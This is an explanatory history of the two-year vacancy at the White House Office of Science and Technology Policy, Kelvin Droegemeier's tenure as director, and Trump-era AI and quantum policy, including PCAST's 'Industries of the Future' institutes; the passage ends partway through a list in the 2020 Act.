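# Kelvin Droegemeier and the two-year vacancy at the White House science office

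## Who ran White House science and AI policy while OSTP had no director?

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the US president on science and technology. It had no director from 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump took office, until 2 January 2019, when the Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist from the University of Oklahoma. During that time Ted Wackler, a career civil servant, held the title of acting director, but Michael Kratsios, a political appointee aged about thirty, ran the office in practice.

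Artificial intelligence (AI) became a matter of national policy in those two years. China published a plan to lead the world in AI, and US researchers complained that the White House had no such plan. By 2020 the Trump administration had put AI on its list of "Industries of the Future" and promised to double nondefense federal research budgets for AI and for quantum information science, which uses quantum physics for computing, communication and sensing. Droegemeier was director by then, but Kratsios had begun much of the AI work before Droegemeier arrived, and the main quantum law came from Congress.

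### What OSTP does

Congress created OSTP in 1976, three years after Richard Nixon abolished its predecessor. The law makes the director an adviser to the president on any national question with a scientific side, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). The president nominates the director and up to four associate directors, and the Senate votes on them.

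"Science adviser" is an informal term for the president's chief adviser on science, usually the OSTP director. No statute creates such a post. Some presidents have also made that person an assistant to the president, a title that needs no Senate vote and can bring better access to the president. Barack Obama's OSTP director, the physicist John Holdren, had this title, but George W. Bush's director, John Marburger, and Droegemeier did not.

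Federal agencies coordinate their research through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which Bill Clinton set up in 1993. Officially, the president chairs it and cabinet members attend, but they rarely do, and OSTP staff run its business with agency officials.

OSTP advises on research budgets but does not control them. Each year it joins the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, in sending agencies a memorandum of research priorities. It advises the agencies while they draft their proposals, then helps OMB review them. The president and the OMB director decide what to request, but Congress decides what to appropriate, and the two amounts can differ widely. For fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017, Trump sought steep cuts to science, and Congress mostly refused them, according to Government Executive's *Science in the Age of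 Trump*. Proposed cuts can still slow spending before Congress acts. David Sutter, a retired Energy Department physicist, told the magazine that a sensible program manager spends at the lower rate until then.

### The length of the vacancy and the search for a director

The OSTP director's post was vacant for 712 days, by far the longest vacancy since 1976 (Behrens, 2019, *Senate Confirms OSTP Director, Several Other Science Nominations Expire*, American Institute of Physics). The previous record was 276 days, set under Bush in 2001. Trump passed it on 23 October 2017, according to a *Nature* report quoted in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Fails to Appoint Science Advisor*.

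Nearly all of the extra time passed before Trump named anyone. Physics Today's *Trump trails predecessors in appointing science agency administrators* dates Bush's announcement of Marburger's selection to 25 June 2001, about five months into his term. Trump announced Droegemeier's selection on 1 August 2018, more than eighteen months into his. Confirmation then took four months for Marburger and five for Droegemeier.

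The White House looked for candidates. After the election Trump met William Happer, a Princeton physicist who sees no problem in rising carbon dioxide, and David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist. In July 2017 an unnamed official told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that the choice could be "locked in within the next 4 to 6 weeks". The official said the White House wanted a capable manager with scientific credentials and ideas for serving the administration's goals of jobs, growth and less regulation. In October another official told the Washington Post that there was a short list. Mooney's *Trump has taken longer to name a science adviser*, published in the Post, compared Trump with earlier presidents. Government Executive reported that Bill Gates turned down an informal approach. It is not publicly known who else was on the short list or when Droegemeier joined it.

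The White House gave no reason for the delay, but people outside it have suggested several. In Scientific American's *Trump’s Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree*, Happer guessed that Trump saw little use in the kind of nominee the Senate would accept, and doubted that he himself could be confirmed. Zuoyue Wang, a historian of science, pointed to the rift between scientists and the administration over climate change and arms control, and to prominent researchers' reluctance to serve under Trump. Holdren thought the pool of candidates was small because few conservative scientists would deny the reality of climate change.

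Neal Lane, a science adviser to Clinton, partly blamed poor planning before the election, and there is some evidence for that. Holdren said in CBS News' *Donald Trump's science office is a ghost town* that Trump's transition team had contacted OSTP's leaders once, a week before the inauguration, for exactly one hour. But a bad transition explains a slow start better than it explains a year and a half without a nominee. Happer's account also has a weakness, because Droegemeier met no open opposition in Congress, so a candidate acceptable to both Trump and the Senate did exist.

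### Staff

OSTP had about 130 people in 2016. Eos reported 35 by the end of June 2017, when the last scientists in the science division left, and 36 a month later. In October, Nature reported about 38, while the official who spoke to the Washington Post claimed more than 40. CBS News reported 45 in November, most of them with no background in science. By February 2018 the office had about 50 people. Droegemeier put the figure at "65, 70" in April 2019 (AIP, *Transcript of FYI phone interview with Kelvin Droegemeier on 4/19/2019*, 2019).

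Officials disputed the comparison with 2016. Nextgov's *This is What The White House Science And Tech Office Has Been Up To* (2018) reports one official's claim that a staff of 50 was on a par with Obama's early years, and Kratsios argued that a smaller office was closer to the historic average. They had a point, since the office had grown a great deal under Obama, largely with staff on loan from other agencies. But their argument does not account for the summer of 2017, when OSTP had 35 people and no scientists left in its science division.

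### Wackler, Kratsios and the "triumvirate"

A week before leaving office, Obama set out who would act as OSTP director if the post fell vacant (*Memorandum on Designation of Officers or Employees*, 2017). The four associate directors came first, followed by the chief of staff, the deputy chief of staff and the general counsel. After Obama's appointees left, Wackler, the deputy chief of staff, who had served under earlier administrations, acted as director.

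Lists of directors show Wackler as acting director until Droegemeier took over, but the Vacancies Act should have ended his "acting" status on 16 November 2017. Thomas (2018) explained in *Many Science Leadership Positions Remain Vacant After Trump’s First Year* that officials lost that status on that date if Trump had nominated nobody for the posts they were filling. OSTP had no nominee at the time. In February 2018 a White House official described the leadership as a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Wackler and the general counsel, Rachael Leonard.

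Most outsiders saw Kratsios as the man in charge. He had studied politics at Princeton and had been chief of staff to Peter Thiel, the technology investor who backed Trump's campaign. Nextgov's *Is Trump Eliminating the White House Science and Tech Office?* (2017) reported that in March 2017 he was the only person Trump had named to the staff of the chief technology officer, a part of OSTP that had employed about 24 people under Obama. He became deputy chief technology officer while the chief's post was vacant. That August he and the OMB director, Mick Mulvaney, issued the yearly memorandum on research priorities, OSTP's main instrument in the budget process.

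Holdren had heard that Kratsios was intelligent, energetic and well-meaning, but thought he lacked the standing for the job. He told Government Executive that Kratsios had no direct access to Trump, so he could send him a memo or get an appointment only through someone who did. Droegemeier later credited Kratsios with "running OSTP from the early days of the administration". The Senate confirmed Kratsios as an associate director of OSTP in August 2019, when he also became chief technology officer. He became director of OSTP in March 2025, during Trump's second term.

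### AI policy from 2016 to 2018

The Obama White House left behind three reports on AI. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered policy questions, and a strategic plan for federal AI research came out in October 2016. A report on automation and the economy followed in December. Obama's officials wanted more public money for basic research, more students trained in the field and more specialists recruited from abroad.

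China's government took up similar ideas in July 2017, with a plan to lead the world in AI and build an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Elsa Kania, an analyst who helped translate the plan, said the American reports were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. The New York Times published her remark in February 2018 in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, along with complaints from American specialists. Tim Hwang, who directed a fund for research on AI ethics, was still waiting for the White House "to provide some direction". Jack Clark, then head of policy at the AI lab OpenAI, saw useful small projects but no central strategy. Thomas Kalil, who had led OSTP's technology division under Obama, objected to the research cuts Trump had requested.

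Kratsios answered that AI had been a priority "since Day 1". He said that many of his staff worked on it and that he met with the interagency AI committee set up under Obama. He saw the agencies as the front line of AI policy and the White House as "a convener and a coordinator". The August 2017 memorandum had told agencies to give priority to machine learning and autonomous systems, and the February 2018 budget request had named AI as a research priority. These documents gave his claim some support, but neither was a strategy. When CBS News had asked about AI three months earlier, a White House official could cite only the Obama-era committee and a single policy lead.

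Spending figures did not settle the argument. The administration told the Times that the government had spent $3 billion on AI research in 2017, compared with the Obama OSTP's count of about $1 billion for 2015, but conceded that the two figures might not be comparable. In May 2018 it claimed growth of "over 40%" since 2015, much less than the threefold increase those figures imply.

The administration held its first large public event on AI, a summit, on 10 May 2018. More than 100 officials, academics and business leaders attended, including people from Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. In a speech printed in OSTP's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018), Kratsios promised a "free-market approach". He said the government would fund research and open its data to researchers, but that otherwise the best thing it could do was often "to get out of the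 way".

He also announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence under the NSTC. OSTP, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would chair it, and the government's most senior research officials would be members. The committee was to advise the White House on research priorities, improve planning across agencies, consider partnerships with industry and universities, and find ways for researchers to use federal data and computers.

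Reactions ranged from relief to disappointment. In Fox Business' *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, Dean Garfield, head of a technology trade group, called the White House's attention to AI "better late than never". In the same report, Robert Seamans, an economist who had worked in Obama's White House, spoke of "a huge missed opportunity up until this point". MIT Technology Review's *The White House says a new AI task force will protect workers* called the committee a relatively small gesture compared with what other countries had announced, and noted that the administration was reluctant to offer an overarching plan or new money.

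The committee first met in June 2018, and by then OSTP also had an assistant director for AI, Jim Kurose. In September, Representatives Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, acknowledged these steps in *Rise of the Machines* (2018), but urged the administration to build on Obama's three reports and see that agencies carried out their recommendations. Part of this work was already under way. At its second meeting, on 30 November, the committee discussed public comments on the 2016 research plan and how to track its execution, according to OSTP's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018). Trump's officials were still working from Obama's plan two years after its publication, though they were revising it. The administration released its own strategy, the American AI Initiative, in February 2019.

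Quantum research moved faster because Congress took it up. Members of both parties sponsored the National Quantum Initiative Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 348 votes to 11, according to Optics & Photonics News' *NQI*. Trump signed it on 21 December 2018, twelve days before Droegemeier's confirmation. The act authorized about $1.2 billion over five years for work at NSF, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, though Congress still had to appropriate the money each year. It also called for a coordination office inside OSTP, which OSTP chartered in March 2019.

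### Did the vacancy do harm?

Democrats in Congress argued early on that the vacancy mattered. In May 2017, seven members of the House Science Committee wrote to Trump that without a qualified scientist at OSTP he would stay "vulnerable to misinformation and fake news", according to STAT's *Science Committee Dems to Trump* (2017). In November, seven senators argued that OSTP had lacked key leaders when three hurricanes struck that autumn, and that the president had made decisions on Iran and North Korea without a science adviser. The House committee's Democrats wrote again in January 2018.

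Holdren made the most detailed case. He told Eos that an office of 35 could not "remotely" do what his had done, and that the 2018 budget request showed that nobody had spoken up for science while OMB was writing it. CBS News reported that OSTP's post for research budgets was empty at the time. Even Happer, who defended Trump against the charge of hostility to science, thought that help from OSTP would have produced a better budget. Holdren was more careful about other decisions, and would not claim that a scientist in the room would have kept the United States in the Paris climate agreement.

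Holdren said that the administration's late start on AI reflected a weak commitment to technology, and mentioned in the same remarks that his old job was still unfilled. But Kratsios defended limited federal involvement on principle, and a director chosen by the same president might well have agreed with him. Deborah Stine, who had worked on science policy in Obama's White House, told the Washington Post that an unqualified director, or one who lacked independence, could do more harm than having no director.

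Droegemeier gave the fullest defense of the office once he was running it. In the April 2019 interview, he said the lights had been "very much on" and that, while preparing for his Senate hearing, he had found 80 or more projects under way, on subjects from space weather and opioids to quantum research and AI. He was defending colleagues in his own administration, and a count of projects does not show how far along any of them were. Still, the AI committee's meetings and the work on the 2016 plan partly support his account.

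Droegemeier conceded that the vacancy had affected OSTP's work on research security. This is the protection of scientific work against theft and exploitation by foreign governments, above all China's. Universities and agencies had grown worried about it, and every university president he had met named it among their highest priorities. "Because there has not been an OSTP director," Droegemeier said, the office "has not really been active in this arena". Other agencies had acted on their own in the meantime, but no one had brought them together with the universities, the kind of coordination Kratsios had called the White House's proper role in AI.

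## How was Droegemeier appointed, and what did the new director say about AI?

Droegemeier, a meteorologist, took office in January 2019, a month before Trump signed the executive order that became the administration's AI strategy. His remarks on AI dealt mostly with how the government should count, coordinate and share AI research. Kratsios remained the main public voice on AI policy.

### Career

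Droegemeier earned a doctorate in atmospheric science at the University of Illinois in 1985 and joined the University of Oklahoma, where he built computer models to predict severe storms. In 1989 he and a colleague, Doug Lilly, founded a storm prediction center there with NSF money, and Droegemeier directed it from 1994 to 2006. He traced his interest in science policy to having to find matching funds from industry and other sources for a 1987 NSF award (Thomas and Ambrose, 2018, *Trump Picks Meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier to Lead White House Science Office*).

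Presidents of both parties had already appointed Droegemeier to the National Science Board, which governs NSF. George W. Bush nominated him in 2004, and Obama gave him a second term. He served 12 years, the last four as vice chair. He became the University of Oklahoma's vice president for research in 2009 and the state's secretary of science and technology in March 2017.

He also testified often before Congress, where he defended how NSF chooses grants and the payments universities receive for research overheads. In June 2017 he and Daniel Reed argued against cutting federal research in the Des Moines Register, writing that underfunding risked "losing an entire generation of researchers".

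### Nomination and confirmation

Trump announced the choice on 1 August 2018, and leading scientists welcomed it. NSF's director, France Córdova, called Droegemeier "a thoughtful advocate for all aspects of science". Neal Lane, Clinton's former adviser, and Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, wrote to the Senate in support.

The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on Droegemeier's nomination on 23 August. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had led two letters to Trump about the vacancy, told him that she had waited 578 days for a nomination. Senators of both parties praised Droegemeier, as Ambrose (2018) reported in *OSTP Director Nominee Kelvin Droegemeier Receives Bipartisan Backing at Senate Hearing*. The committee approved the nomination by voice vote on 5 September, according to its *Thune Statement on Confirmation of White House OSTP Director*.

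The full Senate then took almost four months to act. The reason for the delay is unclear, since both parties supported Droegemeier. The Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 2 January 2019, the last full day of that Congress. Several other science nominations expired without a vote.

Droegemeier formally took office on 11 January, during a partial government shutdown. A week later, Kramer (2019) wrote in *A new member of the science adviser fraternity* that he was waiting for the shutdown to end before going to Washington. Vice President Mike Pence ceremonially swore him in again on 11 February.

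### Answers on political interference

Several senators asked how Droegemeier would protect government scientists from political pressure. He said science must be free from interference and "has to lead the way" in establishing the facts, and that a director should bring unbiased results to the president. OSTP had helped agencies write their scientific integrity policies, and he wanted it to check that the agencies followed them.

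Droegemeier was more guarded on climate change. When Senator Bill Nelson asked in writing whether human activity was the dominant cause of recent warming, he answered that it played "a significant role", in addition to natural variability. When Senator Ted Cruz asked whether only one view of climate was acceptable, he said that science loses when people "vilify and marginalize other voices".

He spoke more plainly once in office. In July 2019 he told a House subcommittee that the warming of the past 70 to 100 years was "predominantly" due to human activity, a conclusion Trump had rejected. He said less about interference. The subcommittee's chairman, José Serrano, raised the case of a State Department official who resigned after the White House blocked his written testimony on climate risks, then asked about guidance on editing such testimony. Droegemeier replied that documents went through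 a clearance process and that OSTP did not see all of them.

### Answers on AI

The committee's chairman, John Thune, asked at the hearing how Droegemeier would keep the United States ahead of China in AI and quantum research. Droegemeier called quantum information science "the next major revolution". He said AI could analyze financial data, help doctors with diagnoses and match veterans with jobs. On policy, he pointed to the research memorandum OSTP had already issued under Kratsios, the summits it had held and the two assistant directors it had appointed for AI and quantum research.

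Droegemeier went further in his written replies, which appear in the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025). Senator Todd Young, a Republican, asked whether he supported a national AI strategy involving the whole government, and he said yes. When Young asked about a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI, Droegemeier promised to work with him but did not endorse the bill.

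Two Democrats, Tom Udall and Gary Peters, asked about bias, ethics and public trust in AI. Droegemeier replied that Americans had to trust AI if the country was to keep its lead, and that "American values", including respect for individual rights, should shape the technology. He cited NSF's research on algorithmic bias and a DARPA program on "explainable" AI, which aims to build systems that can give reasons for their outputs. He wrote that OSTP could help by making trustworthy, less biased AI a priority for every agency that studied or used it.

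This proposal was definite but covered only the government's own research and systems. Droegemeier supported transparency, accountability and fairness in federal uses of AI, but he wanted only to "encourage" companies to consider the same principles. He also wanted research on explainable AI to be done without compromising trade secrets. The passage on NSF and DARPA recurs almost word for word in the replies to Young, Udall and Peters, so it was probably stock text. Thune had asked for all the answers by the following Monday.

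Udall also asked about security risks from China. Droegemeier wrote about intellectual property theft and "the threat posed by foreign researchers working on highly sensitive projects". He promised to work with the National Security Council and with the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies.

### The AAAS speech and the "thematic portfolio"

Droegemeier gave his first public speech as director on 15 February 2019, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Trump had signed the AI order four days earlier. The speech was about research as a whole, and he cited AI as an example of a problem in managing it.

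The government usually budgets for research by agency and program. Droegemeier wanted officials to think also in "thematic portfolios", each covering all the work on a subject, whichever agency, company, university or charity paid for it. This was hard for a subject like AI, which draws on computer science, applied mathematics, industrial engineering, psychology and ethics. According to *Droegemeier Outlines Agenda in First Speech as OSTP Director* (Thomas, 2019), this breadth meant that nobody could easily say how much money went into AI or how many students and researchers worked on it. GeekWire reported that Droegemeier asked what the future demand for AI would be and what resources the country could bring to it, and answered that "we don't really have a clue".

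Droegemeier had used the method in Oklahoma and described it in his written answers to the Senate. Officials first list the people, knowledge, facilities and money they already have, and judge where these make them competitive. They then try to combine resources from separate departments or organizations. Droegemeier said this had let a state with modest means take on problems it otherwise could not have. At the national level, he expected it to reduce duplication and show where federal money was most needed, given what others were already funding.

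He also proposed a review of all American research every four years. Thomas reported that Droegemeier compared this to his own field, where a weather model has to start from current conditions, and said research policy should likewise start with a clear picture of the country's capabilities. By April he thought a review every seven years was more realistic, and he wanted it to lead to plans reaching 20 or 30 years ahead. He told AIP that he had received a draft framework for the review that day.

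Holdren thought Droegemeier would do "a great job". Rush Holt, the head of AAAS, liked the speech but said of its proposals, "At the moment, it's just talk." The speech's diagnosis was sound, at least for AI, because a year earlier the administration could not say whether its own figure for AI spending was comparable with Obama's. But Droegemeier said he was not proposing a wholesale change to research budgets, and OSTP had no power to direct what companies and charities spent.

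In the April interview, Droegemeier mentioned AI only in passing, in a list of OSTP projects and again as an example of a portfolio. He said nothing about its risks or regulation, but the interviewers did not ask about them.

### The July 2019 testimony

On 24 July 2019, Droegemeier gave a fuller account of AI policy to the House subcommittee that handles OSTP's budget. The transcript is in the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2020* (2020). Robert Aderholt, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked how the administration would carry out its new AI research plan and how the plan would affect future budgets.

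Droegemeier said that February's American AI Initiative had three parts: research, workforce development and a framework for regulation. The new plan was part of the research effort. The NSTC's Select Committee on AI was helping agencies match their spending to the plan, but OSTP first had to know what they were spending. Agencies had recently been asked for their figures, based on a definition of AI that Congress had put into a defense law. The total was about $1 billion a year, excluding classified work and the Defense Department.

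This partly answered the question he had raised at AAAS five months earlier, because there was now a working definition and a rough total for one part of the federal government. He gave no figure for private research or for the number of people in the field, both of which a full portfolio would have had to include.

He then turned to partnerships among government, companies, universities and nonprofit organizations, which he called "a really critical part of my personal agenda". He said American research was like a V8 engine "running on six cylinders", and that better partnerships would start the other two. FedScoop reported the remarks under the headline *AI needs more public-private partnerships, says OSTP's Droegemeier*. He did not give the subcommittee a target or new program for AI partnerships in that answer.

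Matt Cartwright, a Democrat, read Droegemeier's 2017 article back to him and contrasted it with Trump's budget request for 2020, which sought cuts of 12 percent at NSF and 17 percent at the Energy Department's Office of Science. Droegemeier had called that request "an important down payment on America's future". Asked whether he had advised Trump on the cuts, Droegemeier said no, because the budget was already in place when he arrived.

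### Risks, ethics and regulation

Droegemeier spoke about bias more concretely to the subcommittee than in his Senate answers. He said an AI system's result "might be statistically unbiased, it might be socially incredibly biased", and that researchers had to work out how to deal with the difference. He called the regulatory framework "extremely important" and said NSF was funding research on ethics for that reason. But he did not say what the rules should contain or whether any use of AI needed new ones.

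Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, said at a hearing on 26 June that some agencies had made ethics a priority but that the executive order and research plan "fall short in that regard", as Anderson (2019) reported for the Computing Research Association.

In late 2019 Droegemeier returned to the idea of national values, saying in The Hill's *Staying ahead of the storm* that the main thing was "making sure our principles lead the world" in technologies such as AI. He then called for strong research, which he described in football terms as "very strong offense".

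In these statements, he discussed the risks of bias, unexplained decisions, loss of public trust and theft by foreign rivals. In his written Senate answers and his reply to Aderholt, he did not mention the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, and the legislators did not ask about it.

### The division of work with Kratsios

OSTP had three divisions under Droegemeier, for science, technology, and national security and international affairs. Kratsios led the technology division. As director, Droegemeier outranked Kratsios within OSTP and chaired the NSTC on the president's behalf. But Kratsios had been there for two years and also held the White House title of deputy assistant to the president for technology policy. By the time the Senate confirmed Droegemeier, Kratsios had already "pushed heavily to deregulate the tech sector", according to Nextgov's *Senate Confirms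 OSTP Director, VA CIO on Final Day*.

Rosina Bierbaum, a former acting director of OSTP, told Eos that arriving two years into an administration would be difficult for Droegemeier because much of the organization and the lines of communication were already set. There is good evidence that this was true of AI policy.

Trump signed the order launching the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019, the day of Droegemeier's ceremonial swearing-in. The shutdown had ended on 25 January, so if Droegemeier did wait for it to end before coming to Washington, he had been there for little more than two weeks. The order's research priorities predated his appointment. In a presentation for OSTP (2019), its assistant director for AI, Lynne Parker, linked them to the 2017 research memorandum and to the administration's national security and defense strategies. When she explained the initiative to officials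 in March, she quoted Kratsios on the "free market approach" near the start (Parker, 2019, *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*). Kratsios was still speaking for it a year later, according to Cosmic Log's *White House's top techie touts AI trends* (2020).

In June 2019, the NSTC updated Obama's 2016 AI research plan. The update set out eight priorities, including long-term research and the study of AI's ethical, legal and social effects. The only new priority was to expand partnerships between government and the private sector. Federal News Network's *Updated AI plan calls for more public-private partnerships* connected this priority to Droegemeier's earlier speeches, and of the three policies, the plan is closest to his own ideas. He may have influenced it, but the Select Committee had begun the revision before he took office, and Kratsios's free-market approach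 also favored working with industry.

The February order assigned the guidance on AI regulation to the director of OMB, who was to work with OSTP and other White House offices. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and the final version that November. Under the guidance, agencies were to weigh costs against benefits and avoid needlessly holding back AI. Kratsios presented the draft to the public, and its approach matched what he had said at the 2018 summit.

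### The rest of Droegemeier's agenda

Droegemeier put most of his own effort into the conditions in which scientists work. In May 2019 the NSTC set up a Joint Committee on Research Environments, which he told Congress was among his highest priorities. The committee covered research security, harassment and inclusion, research integrity, and administrative burden.

He had dealt with all this as a university administrator. He wanted other agencies to consider following NSF, which had warned universities that it could withdraw funding over harassment. He also cited surveys in which faculty reported that compliance and other tasks outside the research itself took up more than 40 percent of their time on federal projects. One way to reduce this administrative burden was to have agencies accept the same forms. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected to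 his language about cutting regulation, because a rule that one person finds unnecessary may protect another from harassment or danger.

Research security was the part of this agenda closest to AI, because the government feared losing advanced technology to China. Droegemeier said that while he was at Oklahoma, the FBI had briefed him on thefts and he had seen them happen. He also warned against driving away foreign researchers, whom he considered important to American science.

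By late 2019 OSTP had about 90 lines of work, from ocean debris to space weather. Droegemeier joined the White House coronavirus task force in March 2020, and from 31 March to 22 June he was acting director of NSF while still running OSTP. He left the government when Trump's term ended in January 2021 and returned to the University of Oklahoma. He later moved to the University of Illinois as a professor and adviser on science policy.

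## What was the "Industries of the Future" agenda?

"Industries of the Future" was the Trump administration's name for the technologies it most wanted to support. The list began in February 2019 with AI, quantum information science, 5G wireless networks and advanced manufacturing, and by January 2020 it included biotechnology. Most of the agenda's policies began before Droegemeier took office, but he commissioned the most detailed proposals for what to do next, including a plan for large research institutes that government, companies and universities would run together.

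### From four technologies to five

Trump used the phrase in his State of the Union address on 5 February 2019, when he asked Congress for infrastructure spending that would include "the cutting edge industries of the future". He did not name the industries. Kratsios named the four technologies in an emailed statement that ExecutiveGov (2019) quoted. The White House fact sheet *America Will Dominate the Industries of the Future* (2019) listed the same four on 7 February, four days before Droegemeier's ceremonial swearing-in.

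The fact sheet mostly listed things already done. Under AI, the White House cited the Select Committee of May 2018, and under quantum science, it cited the law Congress had passed in December. It also cited a strategic plan for manufacturing and easier permits for wireless equipment on federal land. The fact sheet included no new program or funding for research.

Biotechnology joined the list within the following year. OMB's acting director, Russell Vought, and Droegemeier signed that year's memorandum on research priorities on 30 August 2019. *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Droegemeier, 2019) included drones and supersonic aircraft under Industries of the Future, but still placed biotechnology under health and the "bioeconomy". By January 2020 Kratsios was counting biotechnology as one of five industries. The next memorandum, in August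 2020, put all five under the Industries of the Future heading and called them the administration's "top R&D priority", according to AIP's FYI.

### Whose agenda was it?

Kratsios presented the agenda to the Senate Commerce Committee on 15 January 2020, alongside officials from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In his written testimony, *Industries of the Future* (Kratsios, 2020), he dated the effort to a White House event on emerging technologies in the summer of 2017, about eighteen months before Droegemeier's confirmation. He gave the same four aims for every technology: basic research, workforce training, "light-touch regulation" and cooperation with other countries. These aims were close to what he had said at the AI summit in 2018.

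Droegemeier worked on the agenda through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that he chaired. Trump had left the council empty, and Holdren was still calling for appointments in February 2019. At its first meeting, late that year, Droegemeier asked the members for a report on the Industries of the Future.

Kratsios, along with Lynne Parker, also advised the subcommittee on AI and quantum research, according to its slides, PCAST's *Enhancing Multi-Sector Engagement in IotF Research and Innovation* (2020). So Droegemeier contributed little to the label or the original list, but he gave the agenda much of its emphasis on partnerships between government, industry and universities, which he had promoted since taking office.

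### What PCAST recommended

PCAST approved its recommendations on 30 June 2020. Their three parts covered research partnerships, education and training, and the national laboratories. Executives from IBM, Bank of America and the chemical company Dow chaired the three subcommittees.

The largest proposal was to raise federal spending on nondefense AI research from $1 billion in 2020 to $10 billion in 2030. The first step, to $2 billion by 2022, matched the administration's existing promise to double the budget. After that, spending would grow by $1 billion a year. PCAST expected American companies to soon spend more than $100 billion a year on AI research and development, according to *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur ‘Industries of the Future’* (Schwarber, 2020). PCAST wanted the public money to go to work such as making AI trustworthy, getting it to learn from less data, and doing basic research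 on security, privacy and ethics.

PCAST also wanted NSF to set up at least one AI institute in every state, at an estimated cost of $1 billion over five years, and to link them so that they could share data and computers. NIST and the National Institutes of Health would prepare large datasets for AI research. NIST would also lead work on an "AI maturity model", which, according to the minutes, would include a framework for assessing the technology as well as standards for fairness, explainability, security, reproducibility and transparency (PCAST, 2020). The subcommittee's chairman, Darío Gil of IBM, spoke of "precision regulations", a phrase that left more room for new rules than Kratsios's usual language.

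For quantum research, PCAST proposed spending $100 million a year for five years on national computing facilities. Scientists at universities and national laboratories would use these much as they already used government supercomputers. Companies were likely to spend about $2 billion on quantum computing over the same period, and PCAST hoped the public facilities would give them an early market. PCAST also wanted "discovery institutes" that would work on basic questions for 15 to 20 years.

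Another PCAST proposal, the "Accelerated Discovery Workflow", combined the two fields. An AI system would first search the existing research on a problem. Scientists would then run simulations on ordinary or quantum computers, and finally use AI to generate new candidates, such as materials or drugs, to test in experiments. PCAST suggested trying this on new materials, for which the government already had a research program.

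The proposals on training were less convincing. NSF would give 50 initial grants of up to $1 million each to local boards that helped people retrain, and PCAST hoped these boards would bring "millions of Americans" into technical jobs by 2025. That comes to at most $25 per person, so nearly all the money would have had to come from elsewhere. PCAST also wanted the United States to attract the best foreign researchers, but Schwarber found no specific measures for this in the report.

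"This is not a report that is going to sit on a shelf," Droegemeier told the council.

### The proposed institutes

PCAST's most ambitious idea was a set of Industries of the Future Institutes. Each would employ between several hundred and a few thousand researchers from government, companies and universities, and would do research that combined two or more of the five industries. The Energy Department would choose the institutes by competition and administer them. PCAST wanted to start with two, one applying AI to manufacturing and the other to biotechnology.

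The institutes were supposed to do basic research and turn it into products in one place. Universities do basic research but seldom develop products from it themselves, while companies avoid research whose results are uncertain or far off. PCAST argued that corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, had once done both, but that no single organization could now bear the risk. Researchers would move freely between an institute and their home institutions, so that people working on a product could take a problem back to those doing basic research. The partners would sign a standard agreement on intellectual property in advance, instead of negotiating over each invention.

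PCAST's *Industries of the Future Institutes* (December 2020) proposed how to fund and manage the institutes. Several federal agencies would provide the money to start each institute, but most of the later funding would come from the other partners. Each institute would probably be a limited liability company, which could collect license fees and pass benefits to its members. It would have its own board and a full-time director, and the sectors would ideally have equal say in overseeing it. A national office would connect the institutes.

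Droegemeier had suggested something similar in his AAAS speech in February 2019, under the provisional name "alpha institutes". They were also meant to revive the spirit of Bell Labs, bring together leading researchers from different sectors and simplify the rules on intellectual property. But Thomas reported that the alpha institutes would be based at universities and colleges and funded "primarily" by industry and nonprofit organizations. Their subjects were also broader, including space exploration, climate change and disease.

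PCAST gave the federal government a larger role than Droegemeier's plan had and tied the work more closely to commercial technologies. Its December plan moved partway back to his, since private and other nonfederal money would eventually pay for most of the research. PCAST did not name any company that had agreed to contribute or say how much an institute would cost. These omissions were serious because the plan depended on companies paying for the kind of research that, by PCAST's own account, they had stopped doing alone.

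### What the government built

PCAST presented the December plan about a month before Trump's term ended. The next steps it listed were town halls, meetings with research associations and possibly a request for public comment. OSTP's April 2022 report to Congress described public-private partnerships in most of these fields, but none of the proposed institutes was among them.

The government did build a network of smaller AI centers, the National AI Research Institutes. NSF launched the program in October 2019 with the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. By April 2022 there were 18 institutes, well short of one in every state, and all had partners from industry. PCAST deserves little credit for starting them, since the program was under way before its first meeting and NSF had already planned six institutes when the report came out.

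New quantum centers also opened at universities and national laboratories, but these came from the National Quantum Initiative Act. In January 2020, NSF and the Energy Department were already choosing where to put them.

The institute closest to PCAST's model was probably BioMADE, an institute for making products with biotechnology, which the Defense Department created in 2020. The department put in $87 million, and companies, universities and other partners were to add $187 million. BioMADE combined two of the five industries and relied mostly on nonfederal money. But it belonged to an existing network of manufacturing institutes, and the Pentagon had started planning it before PCAST reported.

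### The Industries of the Future Act

On 14 January 2020, the day before Kratsios testified, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that used the label. Republican Cory Gardner and Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Gary Peters cosponsored it. The measure became part of the annual defense policy bill, which Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

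The text, reprinted in AGORA's *Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, gave OSTP 120 days to send Congress a report with:

- a definition of "industries of the future";
- the current level of federal spending on civilian research in them;
- a plan to double the spending on AI and quantum information science by fiscal year 2022;
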